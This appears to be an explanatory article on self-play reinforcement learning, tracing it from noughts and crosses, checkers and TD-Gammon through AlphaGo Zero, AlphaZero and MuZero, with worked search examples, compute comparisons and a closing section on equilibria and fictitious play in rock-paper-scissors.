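# Self-play reinforcement learning: finding strategies from a stated goal without human examples

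## Learning from a goal and learning from examples

Self-play is a way of training a computer program by having it act against, or together with, copies or earlier versions of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error rather than from examples of good actions. The program tries something, receives a numerical reward that reflects the result, and adjusts to get more reward. Programs trained this way play chess and Go better than any person, and in the 2020s researchers began to apply the same idea to language models, which generate text.

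The older and more common way to train a program is to have it learn to imitate human examples, which are records of what people did or wrote. A game small enough to work through mentally can show how this differs from learning from a stated goal.

### One game of noughts and crosses

Suppose a program plays crosses in a game of noughts and crosses. The arrangement of marks on the board is the state, and putting a cross in an empty square is an action. The program's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. The simplest policy is a table that lists one move for every arrangement. A complete game is an episode. The program receives a reward only at the end of the episode, say 1 for a win and 0 for a loss or a draw.

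The problem is hard because the player receives no reward until the game ends. Crosses may make five moves in a game, and it is hard to tell from a single number at the end which of them earned it. Most reinforcement learning deals with this through a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, work through noughts and crosses with a table that holds the estimated chance of winning from each state. States with three crosses in a row start at 1, lost and drawn states at 0, and all others at 0.5 as a neutral guess.

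On its turn the program looks up the states that its possible moves would produce and usually takes the one with the highest value. Occasionally it picks at random among the other moves, because it cannot find out the worth of a move it never tries. After each ordinary move it shifts the value of the earlier state a little toward the value of the later one:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α [V(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

Here Sₜ is the earlier state, Sₜ₊₁ the later one, and α a small positive fraction that sets the speed of learning. If α = 0.1 and crosses win a game, the value of the last state before the winning one rises from 0.5 to 0.55. In the next game that passes through the same states, the value of the state before that one also rises, from 0.5 to 0.505. Over many games, the effect of wins and losses spreads backward from the end of the game to the opening, and the program acquires something like foresight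 without explicitly searching through future moves.

Sutton and Barto note that if the opponent never changes and α shrinks at a suitable rate, these estimates converge to the true chances of winning under the program's best play. The moves then become the best possible against that opponent, which is not the same as perfect play. For example, a program that only plays a careless opponent learns to set traps that a careful opponent would avoid.

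A second program could instead learn from several thousand games by experts. For every position in the records, it treats the expert's move as the right answer, and training makes it more likely to produce that move. This is supervised learning. It gives the program a correction at every move instead of a single number at the end of the game, and the program skips the long period of blundering. But training doesn't require the result of the game, and the program learns to model what experts do, including their mistakes. It also has little to go on in positions that experts never reach. Sutton and Barto point out that in interactive problems it is often impractical to collect examples that are both correct and representative of every situation the learner will face. The program that learns from results starts much worse and wastes most of its early games, but human opinion about good moves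 doesn't limit how well it can play.

### What counts as self-play

The program above still needs an opponent. In the first exercise of their book, Sutton and Barto ask the reader to work out what would happen if the program played against itself, with both sides learning.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) extends the term to counterparts that evolve alongside the learner, and its examples include a single language model that alternately sets tasks and solves them. Both uses fit a definition of self-play as training in which the learner's opponents, partners or problems come from copies or earlier versions of itself. Some uses of the term fall outside this definition. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of programs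 that combine learning with tree search (looking ahead through possible moves before choosing one), reports that many of the papers it covers claim to use self-play on single-player tasks, although nothing in their methods pits one version of the policy against another. It attributes some of the confusion to the lack of an accepted definition.

A program that learns to leave a maze, or to beat one unchanging opponent, is doing reinforcement learning in a fixed environment, because its progress does not change the maze or the opponent. In self-play, each improvement on one side changes the problem for the other. Zhang and colleagues describe such an environment as non-stationary from the point of view of each learner. The convergence result for noughts and crosses assumed a fixed opponent, so it does not directly apply to self-play.

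Self-play is usually easy to tell apart from imitation of human examples, but a method named for self-play can also rely on imitation. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning) trains a language model to distinguish answers written by its own previous version from answers that people supplied. The model's opponent is an earlier copy of itself, but the standard of success is human text, so SPIN's results are weak evidence about what a system can do without examples.

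Training on synthetic text, meaning text that a model wrote, is easily confused with self-play because a machine produces the data in both cases. The difference is whether anything scores the result. A model that trains on its own unfiltered output is imitating itself, with no game to win. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) makes a similar distinction, contrasting the multiplayer character of self-play with re-training on a model's own outputs. Some methods have elements of both. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), a generator writes small computer programs, and a second model learns to predict their output piece by piece. The second model is imitating synthetic data in the ordinary way, but the generator learns by reinforcement and gets a higher reward when the data are near the limit of what the second model can manage.

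### Why an opponent of equal strength is a useful teacher

A beginner who plays only against a master loses every game. Every policy the beginner tries earns the same reward, zero, so the beginner can't tell from the results which policies are slightly better. The same problem arises against a very weak opponent, because the beginner wins every game. Games between these extremes are informative, but the information falls sharply as the match becomes more uneven. If the learner wins with probability p, the variance of a win-or-loss result is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0099 for a learner who wins 99 games in 100, about a twenty-fifth as much.

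*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on training methods, describes a scheme that chooses opponents from a stored pool with a weight of this form, x(1 − x), to favour those near the learner's own level. Self-play provides an even match without any selection, because the learner plays a copy of itself. The copy improves as the learner does, so the match stays even and the difficulty rises without anyone having to design harder exercises. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) calls the result a "perfect curriculum". Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, describes self-play methods as teaching themselves which examples to learn from.

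"Perfect" is too strong, because an even match guarantees that the learner can learn something from the games, but what it learns may be narrow. According to the thesis, a learner can also go round in circles, forgetting how to beat earlier versions of itself. Still, the advantage shows up in experiments. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained programs on a four-player card game in which players try to get rid of their cards first. One program trained against its current self, another against saved earlier versions of itself, and a third only against a fixed rule-based player called Smart. Patwa then tested all three against Smart, where an even share of wins would be 25%. The program trained against its current self won 43.5% of games, the one trained against earlier versions won 40.6%, and the one trained only against Smart won 37.8%.

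So the program that trained on Smart did worst against Smart. Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent keeps steering the game into the same few kinds of position, so the learner sees too little of the rest. Each test ran to 1,000 games, which leaves an uncertainty of about 1.6 percentage points on each win rate, so the gap between current and older selves could be luck. Patwa also trained each program only once. And the self-play program occupied all four seats and learned from every decision at the table, while the program that trained on Smart held one seat and got roughly a quarter of the experience per game. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the volume of data rather than from evenly matched opponents, though the extra data is still a practical advantage of self-play.

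### Checkers and backgammon

The idea is almost as old as programming. Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program for an IBM computer in 1952, had a version that learned by 1955, and published a full account in 1959. The program looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in the number of pieces. It learned by adjusting the weights to bring the current position's score closer to the score produced by looking ahead.

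Samuel first had one program learn while playing both sides, with little success. He then split it into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights and they played again. If Alpha lost too often, usually three times, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically to get it unstuck. The program played extremely poorly in its first seven games. Within 21 games, fairly good amateurs were calling it "tricky but beatable", and Samuel reported that it could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 to 10 hours of machine time.

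Samuel himself drew up the list of 38 features from which the program chose, and he fixed the weight on the piece advantage by hand because he thought it defined the task. He observed that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would get better and better at giving its pieces away. Sutton and Barto point out a deeper weakness, that the weight adjustments included no reward for winning. The program's scores only had to be consistent with each other, and consistent scores can have little to do with who wins. They suspect this is why the program sometimes got worse with practice, which Samuel had attributed to the learning getting stuck.

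Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, tied the learning to the result of the game. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes his backgammon program, TD-Gammon, which used a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable weights, to estimate the expected outcome of a position. The network chose the moves for both sides. After each move, a rule from the same family as the noughts-and-crosses update moved the network's estimate slightly toward its next estimate, and at the end of the game toward the actual result. The weights started out random, and so did the play. Early games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in a normal game, until one side won more or less by accident. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own.

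Tesauro had earlier built Neurogammon, a network that learned from a database of expert games with the help of hand-made features and won the computer backgammon championship in 1989. Comparing it with TD-Gammon is an unusually direct way to compare learning from examples with learning from results. After 200,000 games against itself, with only the position of the pieces as input, TD-Gammon played about as well as Neurogammon. When Tesauro gave it Neurogammon's features as well, it played far better than Neurogammon and every other program. The strong versions of TD-Gammon therefore used human knowledge about what to look at on the board, but no human examples of which move to make.

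TD-Gammon 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. Version 2.1, which had trained on about 1.5 million games of self-play and used a short look-ahead, lost one point over 40 games to Bill Robertie, a former world champion. Forty games are too few to settle who is better at a game with dice, but expert analysis of individual moves supported the result. For some thirty years experts had answered certain opening rolls by "slotting", moving a piece to a valuable point where the opponent could hit it, and a program that copied them would have learned to do the same. TD-Gammon rated a quieter move, splitting the two rearmost pieces, more highly. A few leading players tried it and won, and by 1995 slotting had almost vanished from tournaments.

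Tesauro was cautious about extending his result to other games. Backgammon's dice produce varied positions whatever the players intend, and they help ensure that even random play eventually ends. In a game without chance, he warned, a program could settle into a terrible strategy that seems to work only because its opponent uses it too. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. DeepMind removed much of that doubt in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that surpassed all human players without having seen a human game. Some researchers now want to go well beyond games by building general systems that receive only a desired outcome. Whether that is feasible or wise depends on how far a system can get, and by what means, when people give it a goal and no examples, a question Samuel and Tesauro could each answer for only one board game.

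## How a program improves by playing itself

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one. One of AlphaGo's networks had first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which skipped the first stage. It began with random moves, and after three days of self-play it won all 100 games of a match against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

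TD-Gammon learned by moving each of its estimates toward the next one. AlphaGo Zero has a stronger source of corrections. It looks ahead before every move in its training games and trains its network to match the results without looking ahead.

### Looking ahead without trying everything

A program that looks ahead builds a tree whose root is the current position. Each legal move is a branch to a new position, and each reply leads to another. In the classic design, which Plaat traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, a search function explores the tree and an evaluation function scores the positions where the search stops. The scores are usually combined by minimax, which assumes that each side will pick its best reply. The program tries every move in case a quiet one leads to an attack. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used this design.

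Go has too many moves for a program to try them all. The empty board offers 361 places for the first stone, and there are about 17 billion ways to play the first four. Plaat dates the breakthrough to 2006 and the invention of Monte Carlo tree search, which leaves most moves untried. It runs many simulations, each following a single line of play down the tree, and uses the results so far to choose the next line. Early versions evaluated a new position by playing the game out from there with quick, often random moves. These versions brought Go programs to a strong amateur level. AlphaGo Zero keeps the simulations but replaces the quick playouts with a neural network's evaluation of the position.

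### The training loop

The network takes a position s, together with the last few moves, and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

The first output, p, is a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move. The second, v, is a value function, which ranges from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win). θ stands for all the network's adjustable weights, which are random at the start.

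To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. At each position along the way, a simulation takes the move a with the highest total of Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

U(s, a) = c_puct · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have already taken move a from position s, and the sum Σ_b N(s, b) adds up these visits over all the moves available there.
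- Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that those visits reached.
- P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the network gave the move before any search.
- c_puct is a fixed number that sets how much the search explores.

Q is higher for moves that have turned out well so far. U is higher for moves that have had few visits but to which the network assigns a high probability, and it shrinks as a move gets more visits.

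When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program adds the position to the tree, stores its priors, and passes v back up the path to update the averages, switching the sign at each step because one player's gain is the other's loss. After the last simulation, it converts the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π, with π(a) proportional to N(s, a)^(1/τ). When the temperature τ is 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits, and as τ approaches 0, the most visited move's probability approaches 1. AlphaGo Zero used τ = 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, to vary the openings, and a value near 0 after that.

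Both sides play this way to the end, and the rules determine the winner. For every position in the game the program stores s, π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the predicted result and the actual one. The second term multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability and adds up the products. With the minus sign in front, this term is smallest when p equals π. The third term is a small constant c (0.0001, unrelated to c_puct) times the sum of the squared weights. It discourages large weights, which helps stop the network from memorising its training games.

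In AlphaGo Zero these stages ran at the same time. The best network so far produced games in batches of 25,000, and training drew positions at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one and replaced it if the new network won more than 55% of them.

### A worked example

Suppose a position has two possible moves, A and B. The network gives A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2, but B is better. Every simulation that tries A returns a value of 0.1, and every one that tries B returns 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple, let c_puct be 1, count Q as 0 for an unvisited move, and break ties in favor of the move with the higher prior.

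Before the first simulation there are no visits, so both moves score 0 and A wins the tie. Before the second there has been one visit. A scores 0.1 + 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.5, B scores 0 + 0.2 × 1/1 = 0.2, and A wins again. A stays ahead through the fifth simulation, but its lead shrinks because each visit to A increases the divisor in its U. Before the sixth, B scores 0.2 × √5 = 0.447 and A scores 0.398, so the search tries B for the first time and finds a value of 0.5.

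| Simulation | Visits so far (A, B) | Score of A | Score of B | Move taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | A |
| 5 | 4, 0 | 0.420 | 0.400 | A |
| 6 | 5, 0 | 0.398 | 0.447 | B |
| 7 | 5, 1 | 0.427 | 0.745 | B |
| 13 | 5, 7 | 0.562 | 0.587 | B |
| 14 | 5, 8 | 0.5807 | 0.5801 | A |
| 15 | 6, 8 | 0.528 | 0.583 | B |
| 18 | 6, 11 | 0.571 | 0.569 | A |
| 20 | 7, 12 | 0.536 | 0.567 | B |

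After 20 simulations A has 7 visits and B has 13, so the training target π is 0.35 for A and 0.65 for B. Picking moves according to the original probabilities gives an expected value of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. Picking according to π doubles that to 0.36. With AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations, A's share would fall to about 5%.

If training then makes the network's probabilities match the target exactly, the next search of this position starts from priors of 0.35 and 0.65. Another 20 simulations give A 2 visits and B 18, so the target becomes 0.10 and 0.90, and the expected value rises to 0.46. Each search starts from what the previous one found, so the same number of simulations produces a better target.

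The example also shows how the method can fail. If the search had stopped after five simulations, all five visits would have gone to A, making the target 1.0 for A, which is worse than the policy the network started with. If the network had the two values the wrong way round, the search would have moved toward the worse move. The loop therefore needs enough simulations to overturn a bad first guess and real results to correct the values.

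### Why search improves the policy

Silver and colleagues describe the search as a policy improvement step. The network computes p, its initial move probabilities, from a single position. The search checks these against positions several moves later, which are usually easier to evaluate, and when it reaches the end of the game, the rules determine the exact result. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the example of a move that wins a pawn. The network gives the move a high probability, but the search finds that the opponent has a dangerous reply and shifts its visits to a safer move.

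Policy iteration is a classic method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. In small problems where a program can do both steps exactly, no round makes the policy worse. AlphaGo Zero does both steps approximately, with a limited search and a network that only partly fits its targets, so it has no such guarantee.

Anthony, Tian and Barber published the same idea, which they called expert iteration, in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), some months before AlphaGo Zero. The expert is a strong but slow tree search, and the apprentice is a faster network that learns to imitate it. The apprentice then guides the next search, which makes a better expert. They tested this on Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board of hexagons. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against the same search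 without one. The network halved the search's speed, but giving the plain search twice as many simulations raised its win rate only to 56%, so the guidance helped far more than the extra search time would have.

Anthony and colleagues also compared training the apprentice to copy the single move the search chose with training it to copy the whole distribution of the search's visits. The two apprentices predicted the chosen move about equally well, with errors of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one that copied the distribution was about 50 Elo points stronger. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. A distribution shows when two moves are almost equally good, so training can concentrate on the choices that matter. This is also a reason to train on π, as AlphaGo Zero does, instead of on the move it played.

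In one sense, AlphaGo Zero learns by imitating its own search instead of a human expert. This differs from training on unfiltered output because the search adds new information from later positions and from the rules. If the network trained on its own p, the second term of the loss would already be at its minimum, and the policy would have nothing to learn.

How long the program should search depends on what the network is learning. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, points out that a game yields a policy target at every move but only one noisy result. Short searches help v because the program finishes more games, but they do little for p because they rarely depart far from the prior. Wu's Go program, KataGo, searches fully on a random quarter of its turns and quickly on the rest, and it learns its policy only from the full searches. In Wu's tests, this worked better than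 several fixed search lengths.

An accident in Braun's chess project shows how much the loop depends on real results. To save computation, Braun left the late stages of very long games out of the main training targets and searched them less. The program then got worse at winning won positions, so more games reached the maximum length. Those games had no result, so the program trained on the network's own estimate from a shallow search in place of z. At the worst point, 27–32% of games ended this way, and more than a third of the new training positions carried an estimate instead of a result. The poor estimates weakened endgame play further, which produced more unfinished games. Braun restored full searches of the endgame, ran a proper search wherever a game had to stop, and changed several other settings around the same time. The program recovered, but it is unclear how much each change contributed.

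Tesauro worried that games without dice would not produce varied enough positions. Go is such a game, so AlphaGo Zero adds randomness deliberately. Besides varying the openings, it makes random noise a quarter of each prior at the root. Every legal move then has some chance of a visit, and the search can still reject the bad ones. Silver and colleagues report that learning went smoothly, without the oscillation and forgetting that earlier work had led researchers to expect. Their result for Go doesn't prove that self-play always behaves this way.

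### What AlphaGo Zero achieved

The smaller of DeepMind's two versions of AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, at about 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts around 200 moves, playing them one after another would have taken about 12 years, so DeepMind ran many games at once. After 36 hours of training, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol. It later won their match 100–0, with two hours per side for each game. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs spread over many machines.

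The larger version of AlphaGo Zero had a network twice as deep and played 29 million games against itself in 40 days. During training, it rediscovered many standard human sequences and came to prefer some new ones. It then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017.

Neither match isolates the effect of removing human games. DeepMind also changed the network between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new designs on the same data, a better type of layer added more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A lead of 1,200 points is enough to win practically every game, so the new design alone might explain much of the 100–0 score. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it used the same design and learning algorithm but began with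 human games. But it also kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features and quick playouts, which may account for some of the gap.

The cleanest test compared two networks with the same architecture, one trained on human games from KGS, an online Go server, and the other AlphaGo Zero after three days of training. The human-trained network correctly predicted professionals' moves in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. But AlphaGo Zero had beaten it at Go within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won professional games, but the prediction error they list is lower for the self-taught network (0.177) than for the human-trained one (0.207).

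This test also has limits. The KGS games were by amateurs, and the network learned only which move the player chose, not how the alternatives compared. Better human data might have produced a stronger player. The larger AlphaGo Zero was much stronger than the smaller one but matched professionals' moves slightly more often, in 51.3% of positions, so getting stronger did not simply mean playing less like humans.

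Search mattered in matches as well as in training. With five seconds of search per move, the larger AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185. Without search, playing only the network's most probable move, it had a rating of 3,055. That is slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors (GPUs). The network had therefore learned much of what earlier programs had to work out during a game, but most of AlphaGo Zero's advantage over human players depended on search.

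Braun's chess program shows the same pattern in more detail. It rates 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 searches a move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. The first hundred searches add about 800 points, and the last tenfold increase adds 137. (These ratings come from matches against a limited version of the chess program Stockfish, so they aren't comparable with the Go ratings.)

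### AlphaZero: one program for three games

AlphaGo Zero still relied on some assumptions specific to Go. A Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, so DeepMind used each position in eight orientations, which gave the network eight times as much data. The program was also designed for games that always have a winner. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) presents AlphaZero, which dropped both assumptions. It predicts an expected result that allows for draws. It uses the same network design and nearly the same settings for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to play for the side that captured them. DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game.

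AlphaZero also dropped the 400-game test that a new network had to pass, and always played with the latest weights. This worked for DeepMind. Braun at first promoted larger networks when their training loss looked good enough, but one of them was about 270 Elo points weaker than the player it replaced, so Braun went back to deciding by matches.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's result | Positions searched per second (AlphaZero / opponent) | Training time |
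|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses | 60,000 / 60 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | won 91.2% of games | 60,000 / 25 million | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | won 61% of games | not compared | 13 days |

Stockfish and Elmo, the champion programs of 2016 and 2017, relied on evaluation rules that people had written and tuned over many years. They also used alpha-beta search, a fast form of minimax that skips branches that cannot affect the choice of move. AlphaZero searched a thousandth as many chess positions per second as Stockfish but was far more selective about which ones it searched.

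Neural networks sometimes misjudge a position badly. The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) suggests that AlphaZero's search suits a neural network because it averages many evaluations, so these errors tend to cancel, whereas minimax can carry the single worst error to the root of the search tree.

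AlphaZero played on four TPUs and 44 ordinary processor cores, while its opponents had 44 cores and could not use TPUs, so the matches do not show which method uses computation more efficiently. But the result was not close enough for a faster chip to have decided it. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, and that it won 46% of games against Elmo with a hundredth. It also beat a newer Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings by a large margin.

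### MuZero: learning a model of the game

AlphaZero still needed the rules in order to look ahead. When a simulation tried a move, a perfect simulator of the game worked out the resulting position. Outside board games such a simulator rarely exists. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced it with a model that the program learns for itself. Their program, MuZero, has three parts:

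- A representation function turns the board, or the pixels of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs p and v, as AlphaZero's network does.

MuZero trains by taking a position from a game it has played and feeding the next five moves from that game through the dynamics function. After each move, it compares its predictions with the search results from that point in the game and with the game's final outcome. The hidden state only has to contain whatever helps to predict good moves, values and rewards, so it does not have to resemble a board, and the model can ignore details that make no difference to play.

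AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the next position, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. MuZero's search uses the learned model for all three. Its tree can contain illegal moves and continue past the end of a game, but the network learns to give illegal moves almost no probability and to keep predicting the same result once a game is over.

MuZero played its training games under the real rules, which determined the winner, and it was given the list of legal moves in the position where each search began. It had no access to the rules when searching beyond that position, so descriptions of it as playing without knowing the rules are only partly right.

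Even without a simulator, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, with a smaller network. Its model also worked in longer searches than those used in training, which took about 0.1 seconds. When given 10 seconds to search in Go, MuZero still played as well as a program that had a perfect simulator and the same amount of time.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, where it beat the previous best program in 42. This was reinforcement learning in a fixed environment, not self-play. Looking ahead helped less than in Go, and scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations a move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate. But MuZero learned to play Ms. Pac-Man well even with 6 simulations a move during training, fewer than the number of available actions, so short searches can evidently help more than Wu found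 they did in Go. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must do many things right before scoring, MuZero scored 0, while the human testers averaged 4,753.

### What it cost

Game self-play uses far more computation to produce the games than to learn from them. In chess AlphaZero had 5,000 TPUs playing and 16 training the network, and the preprint puts the output at 44 million games. One way to compare such projects is to multiply the number of chips by the time they ran:

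| Training run | Chips producing games | Time | Chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,000 TPUs | 9 hours | 5 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 5,000 TPUs | 12 hours | 7 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 178 |
| ELF OpenGo, Go | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 |
| KataGo (2019), Go | about 27 GPUs | 19 days | 1.4 |
| Braun, chess | 8 GPUs | 2.5 days | 0.05 |

ELF OpenGo was Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. In the last two rows, the same GPUs also trained the network. The comparison is rough because the chips differ and the programs didn't reach the same strength. Wu gives about 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero's Go training, but 5,000 chips running for 13 days come to 178 TPU-years.

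DeepMind's successive programs did not need steadily more computation as they gave up human knowledge. AlphaZero stopped using the symmetries of Go, so it got an eighth as many training positions from each game. MuZero used 1,000 TPUs to produce games and 16 for training, though its chips were newer than AlphaZero's, and each of its simulations takes about as much computation as one of AlphaZero's. Learning the rules therefore added fairly little computation to a process that already required a lot.

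The largest reductions in computation came from better engineering and from restoring some knowledge of the game. KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. It also starts from random play and uses no human games, but Wu gave it some facts about Go as inputs and had it predict the final score and who would own each point on the board. Those extra predictions give the network more information than the result alone, because they can show in which part of the board a game was lost. Many of KataGo's other improvements are not specific to Go, which suggests that AlphaZero needed so much computation partly because it was an early, inefficient version of the method, and partly because it started from nothing.

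### Where these programs stand in 2026

KataGo is still improving. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that its networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days of training by 2022, and also showed that specially trained opponents could beat it. Volunteers have supplied the computing power since late 2020. By mid-2026, KataGo's website listed 1,413 contributors and more than 95 million training games, although only 30 people had contributed in the latest week. The project added a larger network in April 2026 and later that year adopted transformers, the type of network behind large language models. *Transformers are here*, a post by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo now plays significantly better at about the same speed.

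Self-play in board games no longer requires a company's data centre. Braun's chess program, from September 2026, went from random weights to a rating of 3,251 in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. In that time it played 3.25 million games and ran about 100 billion search simulations.

All the board games in this line of research have two players and no hidden information, and one player's gain is the other's loss. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to such games, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address games such as poker, where players cannot see each other's cards.

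## When playing oneself leads to sound play

Each round of AlphaZero's training usually produced a program that could beat the one before it. But beating its predecessor doesn't make a program hard to beat, because its next opponent may play quite differently. For games between two players whose interests are exactly opposed, game theory identifies strategies that no opponent can beat on average, and some self-play methods approach them. In other games, the same methods can produce a program that does well only with copies of itself.

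### A strategy that is safe against anyone

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Rock-paper-scissors, in which both players choose at once, is a small example. The table shows what the player choosing the row receives. The other player receives the same number with the opposite sign.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
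| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third. Any strategy against such a player earns 0 on average, so neither player gains by switching.

Equilibrium play is safe because of how an equilibrium is defined. If one player keeps to an equilibrium strategy, the opponent cannot raise their own payoff by switching away from theirs. Each player's payoff is the other's with the sign reversed, so the switch cannot lower the first player's payoff. The equilibrium strategy therefore earns at least its equilibrium payoff against any opponent, which means at least breaking even in a game that treats both sides alike.

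Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this, as the amount it loses, compared with equilibrium play, to the opponent best suited to beat it. Always choosing rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper beats it every round. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round to an opponent who always plays paper. The equal mix has an exploitability of 0, but it also averages 0 against someone who always plays rock, so a strategy that can't be exploited may still miss easy wins against weak opponents.

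Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play algorithms converge to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. With enough computation and memory, self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind without human data. But the simplest self-play algorithm does not always converge to an equilibrium.

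### Rock-paper-scissors against oneself

In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock and always plays the best reply to its latest version moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and repeats this cycle forever. Each version beats the one before it, but none is better than the version three rounds earlier.

The other learner uses fictitious play, a method that George Brown published in 1951. It plays the best reply to the average of all its past moves. After one rock and one paper, that average is half rock and half paper. Rock earns −0.5 against that mix, scissors 0 and paper 0.5, so the learner plays paper again. Paper and scissors now tie, each earning 1/3. The table assumes that the learner changes its move whenever there is a tie.

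| Round | Reply to latest self | Reply to average | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Paper | Paper | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | 0.33, 0.67, 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors | 0.17, 0.33, 0.50 | 0.17 |
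| 7 | Rock | Rock | 0.29, 0.29, 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 8 | Paper | Rock | 0.38, 0.25, 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 9 | Scissors | Rock | 0.44, 0.22, 0.33 | 0.11 |

The last two columns describe the learner that replies to its average. After 99 rounds that learner has played rock 34 times, paper 32 times and scissors 33 times, and the best opponent would gain only about 0.01 a round against this mix. But the learner never stops cycling through the moves, playing three of one kind and then three of the next, so an opponent who met only the latest version could beat it every time. A program that trains this way has to play the average, for instance by picking one of its past versions at random before each game.

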